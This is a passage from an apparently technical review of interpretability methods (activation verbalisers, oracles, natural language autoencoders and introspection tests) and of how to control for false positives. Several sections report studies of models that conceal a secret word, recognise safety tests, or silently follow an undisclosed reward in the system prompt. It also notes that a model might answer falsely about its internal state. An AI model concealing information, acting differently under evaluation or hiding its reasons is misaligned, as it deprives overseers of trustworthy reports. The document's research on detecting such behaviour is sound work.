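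Guessing could account for part of these scores. A verbaliser that has learned the ten possible countries will sometimes name the right one by luck. A single random guess among ten equally common answers is right 10% of the time, and more often if some answers are commoner than others. Patchscopes, with its 32 outputs per question, has many chances to be lucky. If the outputs amounted to $n$ independent guesses among $k$ equally likely answers, the chance of at least one hit would be

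$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^n$$

With ten possible answers, five independent and evenly spread guesses would include the right one 41% of the time, which is more than Patchscopes scored in either experiment. The real outputs are neither independent nor evenly spread, so this isn't an estimate of the true rate. But the scores were nearly the same whether the target or the verbaliser had the relevant facts. We would expect this if much of the success in both experiments came from having the list of possible answers.

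The researchers had found this kind of lucky guessing on the shuffled dataset, where Patchscopes scored surprisingly well on sports (0.24) and board games (0.27). They asked an ordinary model the same questions 32 times without activations and counted any correct answer. It scored 0.19 on both. The same control would help interpret the experiment in which the verbaliser has more knowledge than the target.

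It is also unclear how much of this information the activations contained. The researchers trained a linear probe on the larger fictional dataset, and it averaged 0.25, no better than the verbalisers. The probe was trained on only 160 people and tested on 40, so its score is uncertain by about seven percentage points. Even so, its low score may mean that the verbalisers failed because the facts were barely present in the activations. A model can have learned where someone is from without retrieving that fact as it processes "My name is". The fictional version is especially hard because the verbaliser has to produce "Veloria" without having seen the word in training.

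All the models in these experiments had about 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The results show that verbalisers can do well on a benchmark without conveying any privileged information, but they are weaker evidence that a verbaliser can never convey facts it hasn't learned.

### The same task with activation oracles

The PersonaQA results of Karvonen and colleagues bear on that stronger claim. The original dataset isn't public, so they rebuilt the shuffled version with 100 people and made sure nobody kept an attribute that matched their name. The oracle had trained on the ordinary version of the model, so it couldn't get the shuffled facts from the text or from its own knowledge.

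The oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time. Most answers in this dataset are shared by only three to five of the 100 people, so each attribute has roughly 20 to 33 possible answers and a random guess would be right about 3–5% of the time. The oracles did about three times as well, so they must have received some information about their targets' knowledge.

The oracles' more varied training may explain much of the difference from Li and colleagues' result. An oracle for Qwen3-8B trained only on the LatentQA data also did poorly on this task.

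The oracles did better than some of the targets on yes/no questions about the invented people, which the targets answered little better than chance. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an oracle may access information the target has trouble using to answer yes/no questions.

But evidence that a method works on average is only weak evidence that a particular answer is correct. An oracle with 14% accuracy is wrong about six times in seven, and it isn't trained to express uncertainty. If someone asks it for a person's favourite food and it answers "pizza", they should usually not believe it.

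### How much a description should change a belief

What matters for a single description is how much more often the verbaliser would make the claim if it were true. Let $X$ be something an activation might encode, and let $D$ be the event that the description mentions it. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(X\mid D)}{P(\text{not }X\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid X)}{P(D\mid \text{not }X)}\times\frac{P(X)}{P(\text{not }X)}$$

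The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Its numerator is how often the verbaliser mentions $X$ when the activation encodes it, and its denominator is the false-positive rate, which is how often the verbaliser mentions $X$ when the activation does not encode it.

In an invented example, a user asks a model about the dose of a painkiller. A researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that the model represents this user as a nurse. The verbaliser writes, "The user is a nurse checking a dose."

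Suppose the verbaliser mentions a nurse for 80% of activations that encode one, and also for 60% of those that don't, because questions about doses often come from nurses. The likelihood ratio is $0.8/0.6\approx1.33$, which raises the researcher's odds from $0.3/0.7\approx0.43$ to about 0.57. The description has therefore raised the probability that the activation encodes a nurse only from 30% to about 36%.

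If the false-positive rate is 5% instead, the ratio is 16 and the odds become 6.9. The probability rises to about 87%, even though the two descriptions could be word for word the same.

The false-positive rate usually matters more than the true-positive rate. Raising the true-positive rate from 80% to 100% would multiply the ratio by only 1.25, while cutting the false-positive rate from 60% to 5% would multiply it by 12. The false-positive rate also affects how much the probability falls when a description doesn't mention a nurse. It would fall from 30% to about 8% with a false-positive rate of 5%, but only to about 18% with a rate of 60%.

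Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured such rates in their work on models that conceal a secret word, counting how often descriptions of one model mentioned another model's secret word. This was rare for most words, but on one Qwen model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with a different secret. Even if the verbaliser always mentioned "book" when that was the secret, the likelihood ratio would be only $1/0.4=2.5$. The researchers say that such false positives explain why the models hiding "book" and "song" seemed so much easier to read than many of the others.

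For the claim to be privileged, the comparison also has to account for the text. If a user writes, "I'm on the night shift and my patient weighs 60 kilos," the activation probably encodes a nurse, but anyone reading the message would guess the same. The researcher learns something new only if the verbaliser's descriptions include a nurse more often for this message than for others that suggest one just as strongly.

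### Estimating the false-positive rate

A scrambled word list is a baseline for readouts given as text. For activations, researchers have several possible baselines, but none is enough alone.

The simplest control is to run the interpretation prompt without a vector, which shows what the verbaliser produces from the prompt alone. However, a verbaliser that has always received a vector may behave oddly without one, so this baseline can be too high or too low.

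A random vector of the same length keeps the format intact, but it may point in a direction that the target's activations never take, and the verbaliser may produce gibberish or generic text in response. A low rate of false claims on random vectors is therefore only weak evidence that the verbaliser makes few false claims on real activations. A real activation from an unrelated text is a better choice, although it won't reveal false claims that arise only when the two texts have similar topics.

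The most informative baseline is an activation from a matched context that lacks $X$. In the example, the researcher could collect questions about painkiller doses from parents, patients and pet owners, and take activations at the same layer and point in each message. If the verbaliser still mentions a nurse, the topic is probably enough to prompt the claim. This control takes work, and it requires some confidence that the target doesn't represent a nurse in those messages.

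Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a control like this to test whether natural language autoencoders can detect that Claude Opus 4.6 recognises a safety test. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them indicated a test. They did the same with ordinary use of Claude for comparison, and flagged two of 50 coding transcripts (4%), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The comparison also included conversations that Anthropic's systems had flagged as harmful, because these resemble safety tests on the surface.

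Applying the same counting rule to both groups was important because, if 1% of descriptions wrongly mentioned a test and the errors were independent, checking 50 tokens per transcript would flag about 40% of ordinary transcripts. Patchscopes has the same problem when any of 32 outputs can count as a hit.

The researchers also rewrote test prompts to make them more realistic, for instance by turning an exam question into a request from someone in a laboratory. Across eleven evaluations, the descriptions indicated a test equally often or less often after the rewriting, though some differences were within the noise. This is useful evidence, but the rewriting also removed cues from the text, so a verbaliser that only recovered the text could produce the same drop. A comparison with a text-only model is still needed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full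 input would probably score well on all of their more general tests.

Another option is to use activations from a different layer, which keeps the text the same. If the verbaliser makes the claim equally often at a very early layer, before the target could have inferred much, the claim probably comes from the words or from the verbaliser. A lower rate at another layer is harder to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles did much worse on the earliest layers, partly because they had never trained on them. A concept may also be present at several layers, in which case a high rate at another layer isn't a false-positive rate.

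Using a different verbaliser can help expose knowledge that doesn't come from the target. If two models with different knowledge give the same answer, that answer is less likely to be one model's invention. So far, this has been difficult across model families. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to describe Llama's activations, its accuracy on the currency questions was zero, compared with 0.79 for a Llama verbaliser. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports better results with a trained adapter that converts one model's activations into inputs another can use. It also reports only a moderate drop in scores when the researchers train only the adapter for a new target. But the scores measure agreement with reference answers, so they don't show whether the answers came from the activations or from the verbaliser's prior.

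All these baselines need enough examples. If a verbaliser makes no false claims on 20 control activations, its true rate of false claims could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To rule out rates above 5%, a researcher needs about 60 controls with no false claims.

### Leading questions

The wording of a question can raise the false-positive rate before the verbaliser has used the activation. The question "Is the user a nurse?" already contains the word "nurse", so the verbaliser can answer yes without using the activation. This wording may also raise the true-positive rate, but that rate was already high and can't go above 100%. The false-positive rate has much more room to grow, so the likelihood ratio usually falls.

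Li and colleagues tested this by adding wrong answers to their questions. In one case, the target model's input was about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin. When they tentatively suggested the forint, the LatentQA verbaliser corrected it to the New Zealand dollar. When they stated a wrong currency as fact, the verbaliser answered, "The official currency is indeed the Shekel." Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy considerably across the six question sets. Harmless rewordings lowered it by about four points on average, but by as much as 60% on one set.

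Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw similar effects when they trained their autoencoders to answer questions as oracles. Simple rewordings of the questions raised or lowered the scores by about ten percentage points. For example, one version asked "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and another asked "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", which contains its own answer. They also found the oracles' false claims harder to recognise than those in unprompted descriptions, because an oracle can build its answer around whatever the question mentions.

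The researchers argue that unprompted descriptions are stronger evidence than answers to direct questions. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English, and the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. If the researchers had asked an oracle whether the model represented the user as Russian, the oracle could have guessed yes. The autoencoder's prompt could not have suggested Russian, because it is the same for every activation and never mentions a language.

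The argument is sound but limited, and the researchers supported it by comparing five transcripts in which the model switched to five different languages. The descriptions regularly mentioned the language the model was about to use and almost never mentioned other foreign languages, so the false-positive rate for a particular language seems to have been low.

But an unprompted description also has a prior, which comes from the verbaliser's training and the fixed prompt. This prior can favour some claims over others, as it favoured "book" in the secret-word experiments. Selection is also a problem, because each description contains several claims, and a researcher who reads hundreds of descriptions will find something striking by chance. The false-positive rate then has to count every claim the researcher would have found equally striking, so it is much higher than the rate for Russian alone.

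When a direct question is unavoidable, it should offer alternatives without favouring one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, then asking again with the two words in the opposite order. The researchers compare the oracle's scores for the two words and average over both orders, which cancels any preference for the word that comes last. Averaging doesn't cancel a general preference for "evaluation", so the question still needs to be tried on control activations.

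In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task, using four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Asking the oracles to rate their own confidence gave no useful signal. When the researchers could list the possible words in advance, the best method was to have the oracle score each one. When the oracle had to answer freely, agreement among 20 sampled answers gave the best-calibrated confidence.

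Scoring a list treats every candidate the same way, so it doesn't lead the oracle towards one answer the way a yes/no question does. But some words may still score highly whatever the activation. Subtracting each word's average score on control activations would correct for this.

### A procedure for one readout

The following steps apply these checks to the nurse example, again with invented numbers.

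1. **Write down the claim and the starting belief.** The researcher writes "this activation encodes that the user is a nurse", estimates a 30% chance that it is true and decides what will count as a mention. "Someone with medical training" might not count. Doing this before looking at any description prevents the claim from changing to fit it. If the idea came from an earlier description, the test needs fresh samples, and the starting belief should not already include that description.

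2. **Ask an open question.** The interpretation prompt doesn't mention nurses, jobs or medicine. The researcher samples 20 descriptions and treats them as one observation, which is positive if at least ten mention a nurse. The samples all come from the same activation, so they are not 20 separate pieces of evidence.

3. **Give the text to a model without the activation.** If an ordinary language model also infers a nurse from the message, the description may be correct but probably adds nothing to what the text shows. The researcher can then remove the obvious clues from the message and start again, or accept that this readout can't settle the question.

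4. **Run the same test on matched controls.** The researcher collects 60 other messages about painkiller doses in which the user is clearly not a nurse, but which have similar wording and suggest a nurse about as strongly to the text-only model. The layer, position, prompt and counting rule all stay the same. Three positive results give a false-positive rate of 5%.

5. **Run it on known cases.** In 20 further messages, the user mentioned being a nurse earlier in the conversation, and the target's replies show that it has taken this into account. Sixteen positive results give a rate of 80%. This may be too generous, because an explicit statement is probably easier to read from an activation than an inference. If the real rate were only 40%, the ratio would fall from 16 to 8.

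6. **Update the belief.** With a positive result and a ratio of 16, the probability rises from 30% to about 87%. With a ratio of 8, it rises to about 77%. With only three false positives, the 5% rate is itself uncertain, and the true figure could plausibly be 14%. At that rate and the original 80%, the probability would be about 71%.

7. **Check the alternatives.** The researcher repeats the test with no vector, with activations from unrelated texts and with an early layer of the same message. If the verbaliser mentions a nurse about as often in any of these, the ratio from the matched controls is probably too high, and the researcher should find out why before relying on it.

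8. **Ask directly only if the open descriptions are unclear.** The question should offer several occupations, in more than one order, and the researcher should put it to every control as well. The answers have their own false-positive rate, so the 5% from the open question doesn't carry over.

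## Can a model be asked directly about its own internal state?

The third route is to ask the target model, with the conversation still in its context, what it was representing or why it answered as it did. This requires no readout or separate verbaliser. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) found that people give plausible causes for their behaviour without having access to the real ones. Language models learn from text full of such explanations, so a model could describe its own processing convincingly without having access to it.

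*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), first published by Anthropic in October 2025, sets four conditions for counting a self-report as introspection. The report has to be accurate. It has to depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. That influence has to run inside the model, not through text the model has already written and can read back. Finally, the model has to register something about its state before putting it into words. If someone steers a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about, it may begin with "I am thinking about" because such answers usually start that way, then complete the sentence with "love". This answer meets the first three conditions but not the fourth. Lindsey claims only indirect evidence that models meet the fourth.

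### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey's main experiment is the injection test, in which the prompt warns the model that a researcher may have planted a "thought". He built vectors for 50 random words and added them to the model's activations from just before the question until the end of the reply. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed a thought, named the right concept, made the claim before using the word, and wrote coherently. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production Claude models claimed to notice one.

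With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. A correct report after an injection is therefore about seven times as likely as a false alarm without one, and perhaps much more. A denial is much weaker evidence. If every failure were a denial, a denial would lower a 50% belief in an injection only to 44%.

Lindsey also injected the vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, to check whether they simply made the model say yes, and found no increase in yes answers. Another prompt tested whether the model claimed a detection just to get a chance to mention the injected concept. It invited the model to name any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and the detection rate was still 18% over 50 trials. Random vectors needed a much greater strength to have any effect, and even then Opus 4.1 reported only nine in 100.

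Some failures show that a concept can affect the answer without the model reporting it. In one trial with "ocean" injected, the model denied any injected thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. Successful replies also contain details that nobody can check, such as the thought feeling "overly intense", and Lindsey warns that the model may be confabulating them.

A model's ability to detect injections depends heavily on its training after pretraining. Base models often reported injections that had not happened, and none had more correct reports than false alarms. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also find that detection is strongest when the model answers as its post-trained assistant character.

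An auditor usually wouldn't warn the model about planted thoughts before questioning it. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 replies suggested the model had recognised the concept.

### Noticing something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its usable replies and named the right concept in 1% to 14%. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, though there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. At its best layer, Llama reported an injection 32% of the time and named the right concept 13% of the time, so about three in five of its reports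 were wrong or vague about the concept.

Of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen named, 75% were "apple", which was not among the injected concepts. If the model could partly read the injected concept, its mistakes should be related words, such as "river" for "ocean". Instead, both models tended to name common, concrete and pleasant words. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is, much as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects guessed at causes.

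But the models sometimes name the right concept, and with hundreds of possibilities this can't be luck. Lederman and Mahowald attribute it to the injection, which continues while the model writes and pushes it towards the word. When they stopped the injection before the reply began, detection hardly changed, but the right word appeared much less often for injections in middle and late layers. Correct names also came later in the reply (15 to 43 words in) than wrong ones (about 12). Lindsey's injections continued through the reply too, so his 20% doesn't show that Claude found the name the same way it noticed the injection.

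Some of the apparent detection may be a tendency to answer yes. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. Lederman and Mahowald then focused on layers where it rarely reported injections into another model. Even there, at one setting, Qwen under injection answered yes in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it gave either of these answers, so an effect remains after these controls, but it is smaller than the raw rates suggest.

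*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions what the models detect. In Lindsey's design, only the trials with an injection are unusual, so a model could succeed by noticing anything odd. The paper adds a "gaslight" condition, which leaves the activations unchanged but uses a prompt telling the model that it is obsessed with some concept. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on none of the normal trials, 11% of trials with a real injection and 49% of gaslight trials.

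That comparison is a little unfair to Gemma, because the only allowed answers were "injected" and "not injected", so a model that detected the strange prompt could not report it. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, manipulation through the prompt. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B classified 40% of real injections as injections and 38% as prompt manipulation. It classified 17% of gaslight trials as injections, so its answers differed between the two conditions, but they were a poor guide to which had occurred.

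These results apply less clearly to Claude, which Singh and colleagues could not test because the experiment requires access to the model's activations. They chose the layer where each open model detected injections best. For Llama 70B this was layer 2 of 80, far earlier than Lindsey's best layer. A vector added so early may affect the model much as a change in the input text would, which would make the two conditions hard to tell apart.

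*Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model learned through training to name concepts injected into its internal state, including some it had not been trained on. Singh and colleagues caution that such training may install a mechanism that works only for this task, in which case the result would not be evidence that the model can report states that arise in ordinary use.

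### Labels that the input gives away

Other studies ask models to report states that arise without injection. Researchers compute a label from the model's own activations on each input, show the model examples of inputs with their labels, and ask it to label new inputs. Success seems to require access to the activations, but Singh and colleagues tested whether the input alone is enough.

In one of these studies, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, the label reflected how strongly a model held to a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" when the prompt claimed that the capital was Rome. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only the initial embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them. For one of the two kinds of label, the classifier was right 50% of the time on Llama 3 70B and 57% on Gemma 3 27B, compared with 46% and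 48% for the models themselves. For the other kind, the classifier was right 55% and 50% of the time, compared with 54% and 42% for the models.

A model could therefore do as well as these models did by learning which names go with which labels, perhaps because some names are more familiar. The classifier removes the reason for thinking that the models used information about their own states, though it doesn't prove that they relied on the names. A text-only model does the same for the benchmarks of activation verbalisers, by removing the reason for thinking that the verbalisers used the activations.

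### What the J-lens adds

Injection tests start from a concept the researcher chose, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also examines one the model chose. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The J-lens listed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they replaced the activation's "Soccer" component with an equal amount of "Rugby", the model named rugby instead. Similar swaps across 14 categories put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

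This is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers built the J-lens from the directions that make a model more likely to say each word. For a stronger test, they split each of their steering vectors for whole concepts into a combination of 16 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part held only 6–7% of the vector's variance. In swaps of equal size, the J-lens part brought the new word into the top five in 59% of trials, and the remainder did so in 5%. The remainder's effect disappeared when they prevented it from changing the J-lens directions in later layers.

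This evidence suggests that a model's answer to a direct question reflects only a small part of what the model represents about a concept. The researchers selected the J-lens part for its effect on words, so the split favours that part, but this did not guarantee that the other 93% would have almost no influence on the answer.

The group also ran a version of the injection test. They began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, and the model's most likely next word was "elephant". The J-lens had already listed "elephant" while the model was reading the question. When they injected "lightning" during the question only, the model named lightning only when its reply called for a concept. Steering during the reply, which is how Lederman and Mahowald explain correct names in their own experiment, can't explain this one. But because the reply began with a claim of detection,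 the test doesn't show whether the model would have noticed anything unprompted.

The model reported "elephant", a word that nobody had injected and that seems to have been its default guess. The word was present in the activations, so the report was faithful in that sense. This complicates relying on self-reports, because a report can accurately reflect an internal state that consists of little more than the model's prior.

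### Models trained to explain their own computations

If models are poor at explaining themselves because they never learned how, training might help. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* describes models trained on three kinds of question whose answers could be obtained by experiment. The first asks which inputs activate a given direction. The second asks whether and how the target model's answer to "Paris is the capital of" changes when an activation is replaced with one from "Rome is the capital of". The third asks how the target model's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint such as "Hint: B" were removed.

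They compared a trained copy of the target with a different model that had received the same training:

| What the model had to explain | Copy of the target | Different model |
|---|---|---|
| Features of Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 70 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Whole activations of Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 21 (Qwen3-8B) |
| A replaced activation in Qwen3-8B | 64 | 54 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| A removed hint for Qwen3-8B | 83 | 58 (Llama 3.1 8B) |

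The rows use different measures, so scores can be compared only within a row. The first row is a judge model's rating of agreement with existing labels, the second is a simulation score multiplied by 100, and the last two are percentages of exactly correct answers. The copy scored higher in every comparison. It also needed less data. With under 1% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final score in the first row, while Qwen reached 35% of its own.

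Singh and colleagues object that this advantage follows from the architecture. A copy already works in the target's representational space, while another model first has to learn a translation. They offer no experiment, but the original results largely support them. Two models closely related to the target, Llama 3 8B and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, both scored 77 on features, as good as the copy. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 13 on whole activations when it had to learn the translation from scratch, and 34 when the researchers fitted one beforehand. Working in the target's representational space seems to matter more than being the same model.

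The objection fits the last row less well. Questions about hints consist entirely of text, so there is no vector to translate, yet the copy still had its largest lead in exact answers. But a copy of Qwen can take a different shortcut by attempting the question itself to work out what Qwen would answer without the hint. Singh and colleagues raise the possibility of such self-simulation when discussing an earlier study of models that predict their own behaviour. Self-simulation gives the copy a real advantage over a different model, but it doesn't require inspecting how the target reached its answer.

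The source of the advantage may not matter to someone who only wants a correct description, but it matters more for ordinary follow-up questions, because these improvements came from training. Before training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that the answer changed in about half. If a user had asked the untrained model whether the hint had influenced it, it would usually have told them that it had not.

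### Explaining a rule learned in training

Another way to test self-explanation is to teach a model a skill and then ask the model how it performs that skill. In early 2026, a group of researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on four tasks, which the models had to answer without writing out any steps. The first two were sorting numbers and solving chess puzzles. In the third, the model looked up the numbers for two symbols in a table, subtracted the smaller from the larger and looked up the result in a second table. The researchers did not tell it to subtract. The fourth was an invented game on a four-by-four board, in which a piece could capture only from certain squares.

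Both models improved at all four tasks. Their explanations of chess and the invented game didn't improve as their play did. Both could often state the sorting rule, but a sorted list was in their context when they did.

In a separate experiment on the invented game, the researchers let the models reason in writing before each move. Both models learned to play, but neither learned to state the correct rules. When asked for the rules, Llama made some up, while gpt-oss-20b kept answering that it didn't know them.

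A variant of the table task shows how easily such a test can mislead. When the hidden step was addition, the trained model stated the correct rule fairly often, but it had guessed addition about as often before any training, so its correct answers were not good evidence of self-explanation.

This is good evidence that learning to do a task doesn't teach a model to explain how it does it, but weaker evidence that the models had a usable internal rule and couldn't report it. The training was narrow, and the models often did worse on slightly different versions of a task, so they may have learned habits that match no simple rule. Long training on chess also damaged their ability to say anything coherent about chess. Both models are small by current standards.

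Plunkett and colleagues (2025) got a better result with simpler content, in a study that Singh and colleagues describe as the most carefully controlled positive result. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose flats, holidays and other things for 100 invented people, using random weights for five attributes such as a flat's size. The weights never appeared in the training text. When asked how much each attribute mattered, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. Without the training, the correlations were close to zero, so common sense about flats can't explain the result. The models may still have been recalling a stored fact about their preferences instead of observing a decision as they made it.

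### A follow-up question or a single activation

In the painkiller dose example, a researcher suspects that the target model takes the user for a nurse. After the target replies, the researcher could ask it, "What did you assume my job was?" Or they could give a verbaliser the activation from the end of the user's message.

When the target answers the follow-up question, it has the whole conversation as input, including its own reply. If the reply used clinical abbreviations, the target can infer from them that it was addressing a nurse, whether or not it represented one at the time. The verbaliser reads an activation from before the reply, which can't contain anything about the reply. The activation may not hold much of the earlier conversation either, which makes false inferences harder but also means the verbaliser can miss something the target represented.

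Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked only for the next word, the model supplied an adjective ("unacceptable"), but the J-lens never listed the word "adjective" while the model read the passage. "Adjective" appeared in the J-lens readout only when they asked what part of speech would come next. So a model can use a property without having its name ready, and still name it correctly when asked. The correct name is therefore poor evidence that the model was already thinking of the property in those terms.

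A model with text in its context will also take the content of its report from that text. Lederman and Mahowald changed the model's reply to the instructions from "Ok." to the name of the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread." At the layer where this helped Qwen most, correct naming rose from 6% to 24%. Detection rose by no more than 11 percentage points at any layer. An ordinary conversation contains many more such clues than the injection test does.

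A model's explanation of its earlier output can draw on its earlier activations and still be invented. Lindsey put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. When he also injected "bread" into the activations before that word, the model said it had meant the word and gave a reason. The text was the same both times, so the model must have used its earlier activations. Its second answer was still false, because Lindsey had written the word himself.

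Asking a model directly also depends on its willingness to answer truthfully. Some older Claude models were reluctant to discuss their internal states, and versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse did better. Lederman and Mahowald found that when their models denied an injection, the odds of "yes" over "no" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but the last layers brought them down again. A model can therefore deny an injection even when its middle layers carry a signal of it, though this need not be dishonesty. A model with a reason to hide something could also give a false answer.

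A verbaliser is a separate run of a model that describes an activation the target model has already produced. The target doesn't have to report on itself, which removes one source of error, but the verbaliser can still make mistakes. For example, it can guess that a text involves a nurse from traces of the words "dose" and "patient" in the activation. A verbaliser made from a copy of the target may also share the target's tendency to give evasive answers.

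Each method therefore needs its own comparison. To check the answer to the follow-up question, the researcher can give a different model the full transcript and ask what job the assistant thought the user had. To check the reading of the activation, the researcher should give the other model only the text up to the point where the activation was taken. If both comparison models also answer "a nurse", agreement between the target and the verbaliser adds little, because the target and the verbaliser could each have inferred the job from the same message.

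## Do the descriptions hold up against what the model does?

Checking a description against the target model's behaviour is a more independent test than having a second model read the same text. Researchers can edit a description, turn the edit into a change in the model's activations, and see whether the model then acts differently. They can also compare a description with what the model does next, without intervening.

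### Editing a description

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) suit the first kind of test because each one includes a reconstructor that turns text back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 plans its rhymes. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break, before the second line began, already mentioned a rabbit. They then did the following:

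1. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. They passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor to get two activations, $\tilde h_{\text{orig}}$ and $\tilde h_{\text{edit}}$.
3. They took the difference, $\Delta = \tilde h_{\text{edit}} - \tilde h_{\text{orig}}$.
4. They added this difference to the target model's real activation $h$, at the line break only, and let the model write the second line:

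$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change relative to the length of the activation. The subtraction largely cancels whatever the two descriptions share, including false claims such as the one about a white jacket, so the experiment tests only the part of the description that the researchers edited.

At steering strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One new line compared the man's hunger to "a ferocious mouse". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

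The edit might have replaced a plan to end on "rabbit", or it might only have made the words "mouse" and "house" more likely. Neither word rhymes with "grab it", so the model had not formed a new plan that suited the couplet. This fits the second explanation better, although a partly disrupted plan could produce the same result.

A more direct test also failed on Opus 4.6. When the researchers replaced the activation at the line break with the one rebuilt from the edited description, the model's behaviour did not change. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" on the older Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The researchers suggest that the plan in Opus 4.6 may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

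### From a reward to a penalty

The second steering experiment is a stronger test because the edit doesn't contain the answer. The system prompt, instructions that precede the conversation, set a reward of 0.2 for even numbers and none for odd ones. The user then asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100. Without the system prompt, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward.

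The descriptions suggested that the model knew even numbers would earn a reward, suspected it was in an alignment evaluation and had not yet chosen between an odd and an even answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the descriptions for the token at the end of the reward definition and edited them to say that even numbers incurred a penalty. They averaged the resulting vector over five descriptions, added it at that token only and repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions.

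The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. In the rhyme experiment, a vector containing "mouse" could have promoted the word "mouse" directly, but the word "penalty" has no such connection to odd numbers. To answer with an odd number, the model presumably had to combine the altered reward with the rest of the prompt. This supports the claim that the description captured something the model used to choose its answer.

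The control with random vectors matters because the model gives odd numbers by default, so any disturbance that stopped the reward from affecting its answer would produce the same result. But a random direction often has less effect than a meaningful one of the same length, so a vector from an unrelated edit would be a better control. Alternatively, "penalty" may simply have made the model more likely to do what the user asked. The researchers could test this by asking for any number at all, because only a changed belief about even numbers would then make odd ones more likely.

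The behaviour is fragile. The share of even answers depended on the size of the reward and on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

### Predicting a story

Steering takes effort, so researchers can test only a few claims this way. Descriptions often include predictions of what the model is about to write, and these are easier to check by comparing them with the finished text.

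In *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* (2026), Bai tested whether descriptions from the released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B predicted what the model would write. The prompts asked for short stories, for example about a lighthouse keeper. A language model extracted predictions from the descriptions at every token of the prompt, and Bai's group discarded those that only repeated the prompt. Of the remaining predictions, 60.8% were consistent with the story Qwen wrote.

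This figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. Anyone could predict from the prompt that a story about a lighthouse keeper will probably include the sea and a storm. A useful comparison would be the score of a language model that saw only the prompt and made the same number of predictions.

Bai's group turned predictions from the NLA's descriptions into questions for Qwen. Its answers matched the story it later wrote 44.3% of the time, or 47.7% after training on the task. The descriptions may therefore have contained information that direct questions didn't elicit. However, the questions covered only subjects that appeared in the descriptions, which can leave out whatever is hard to predict, while Qwen had to answer every question.

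The descriptions were much less useful for answering questions chosen beforehand. A language model wrote questions about each finished story, such as how long it was, what the characters were called and whether the lighthouse was old. The descriptions addressed fewer than 5% of them.

Activation oracles can answer such questions, but the activations gave them little advantage. On Qwen 2.5 7B, an oracle trained on the story task did about as well as a copy of the model trained to answer from the prompt. An untrained model that received the activations also had some success, so part of the oracle's score may come from general ability. The oracles did worse on questions derived from NLA descriptions, answering 20.1% correctly before training and 27.3% after.

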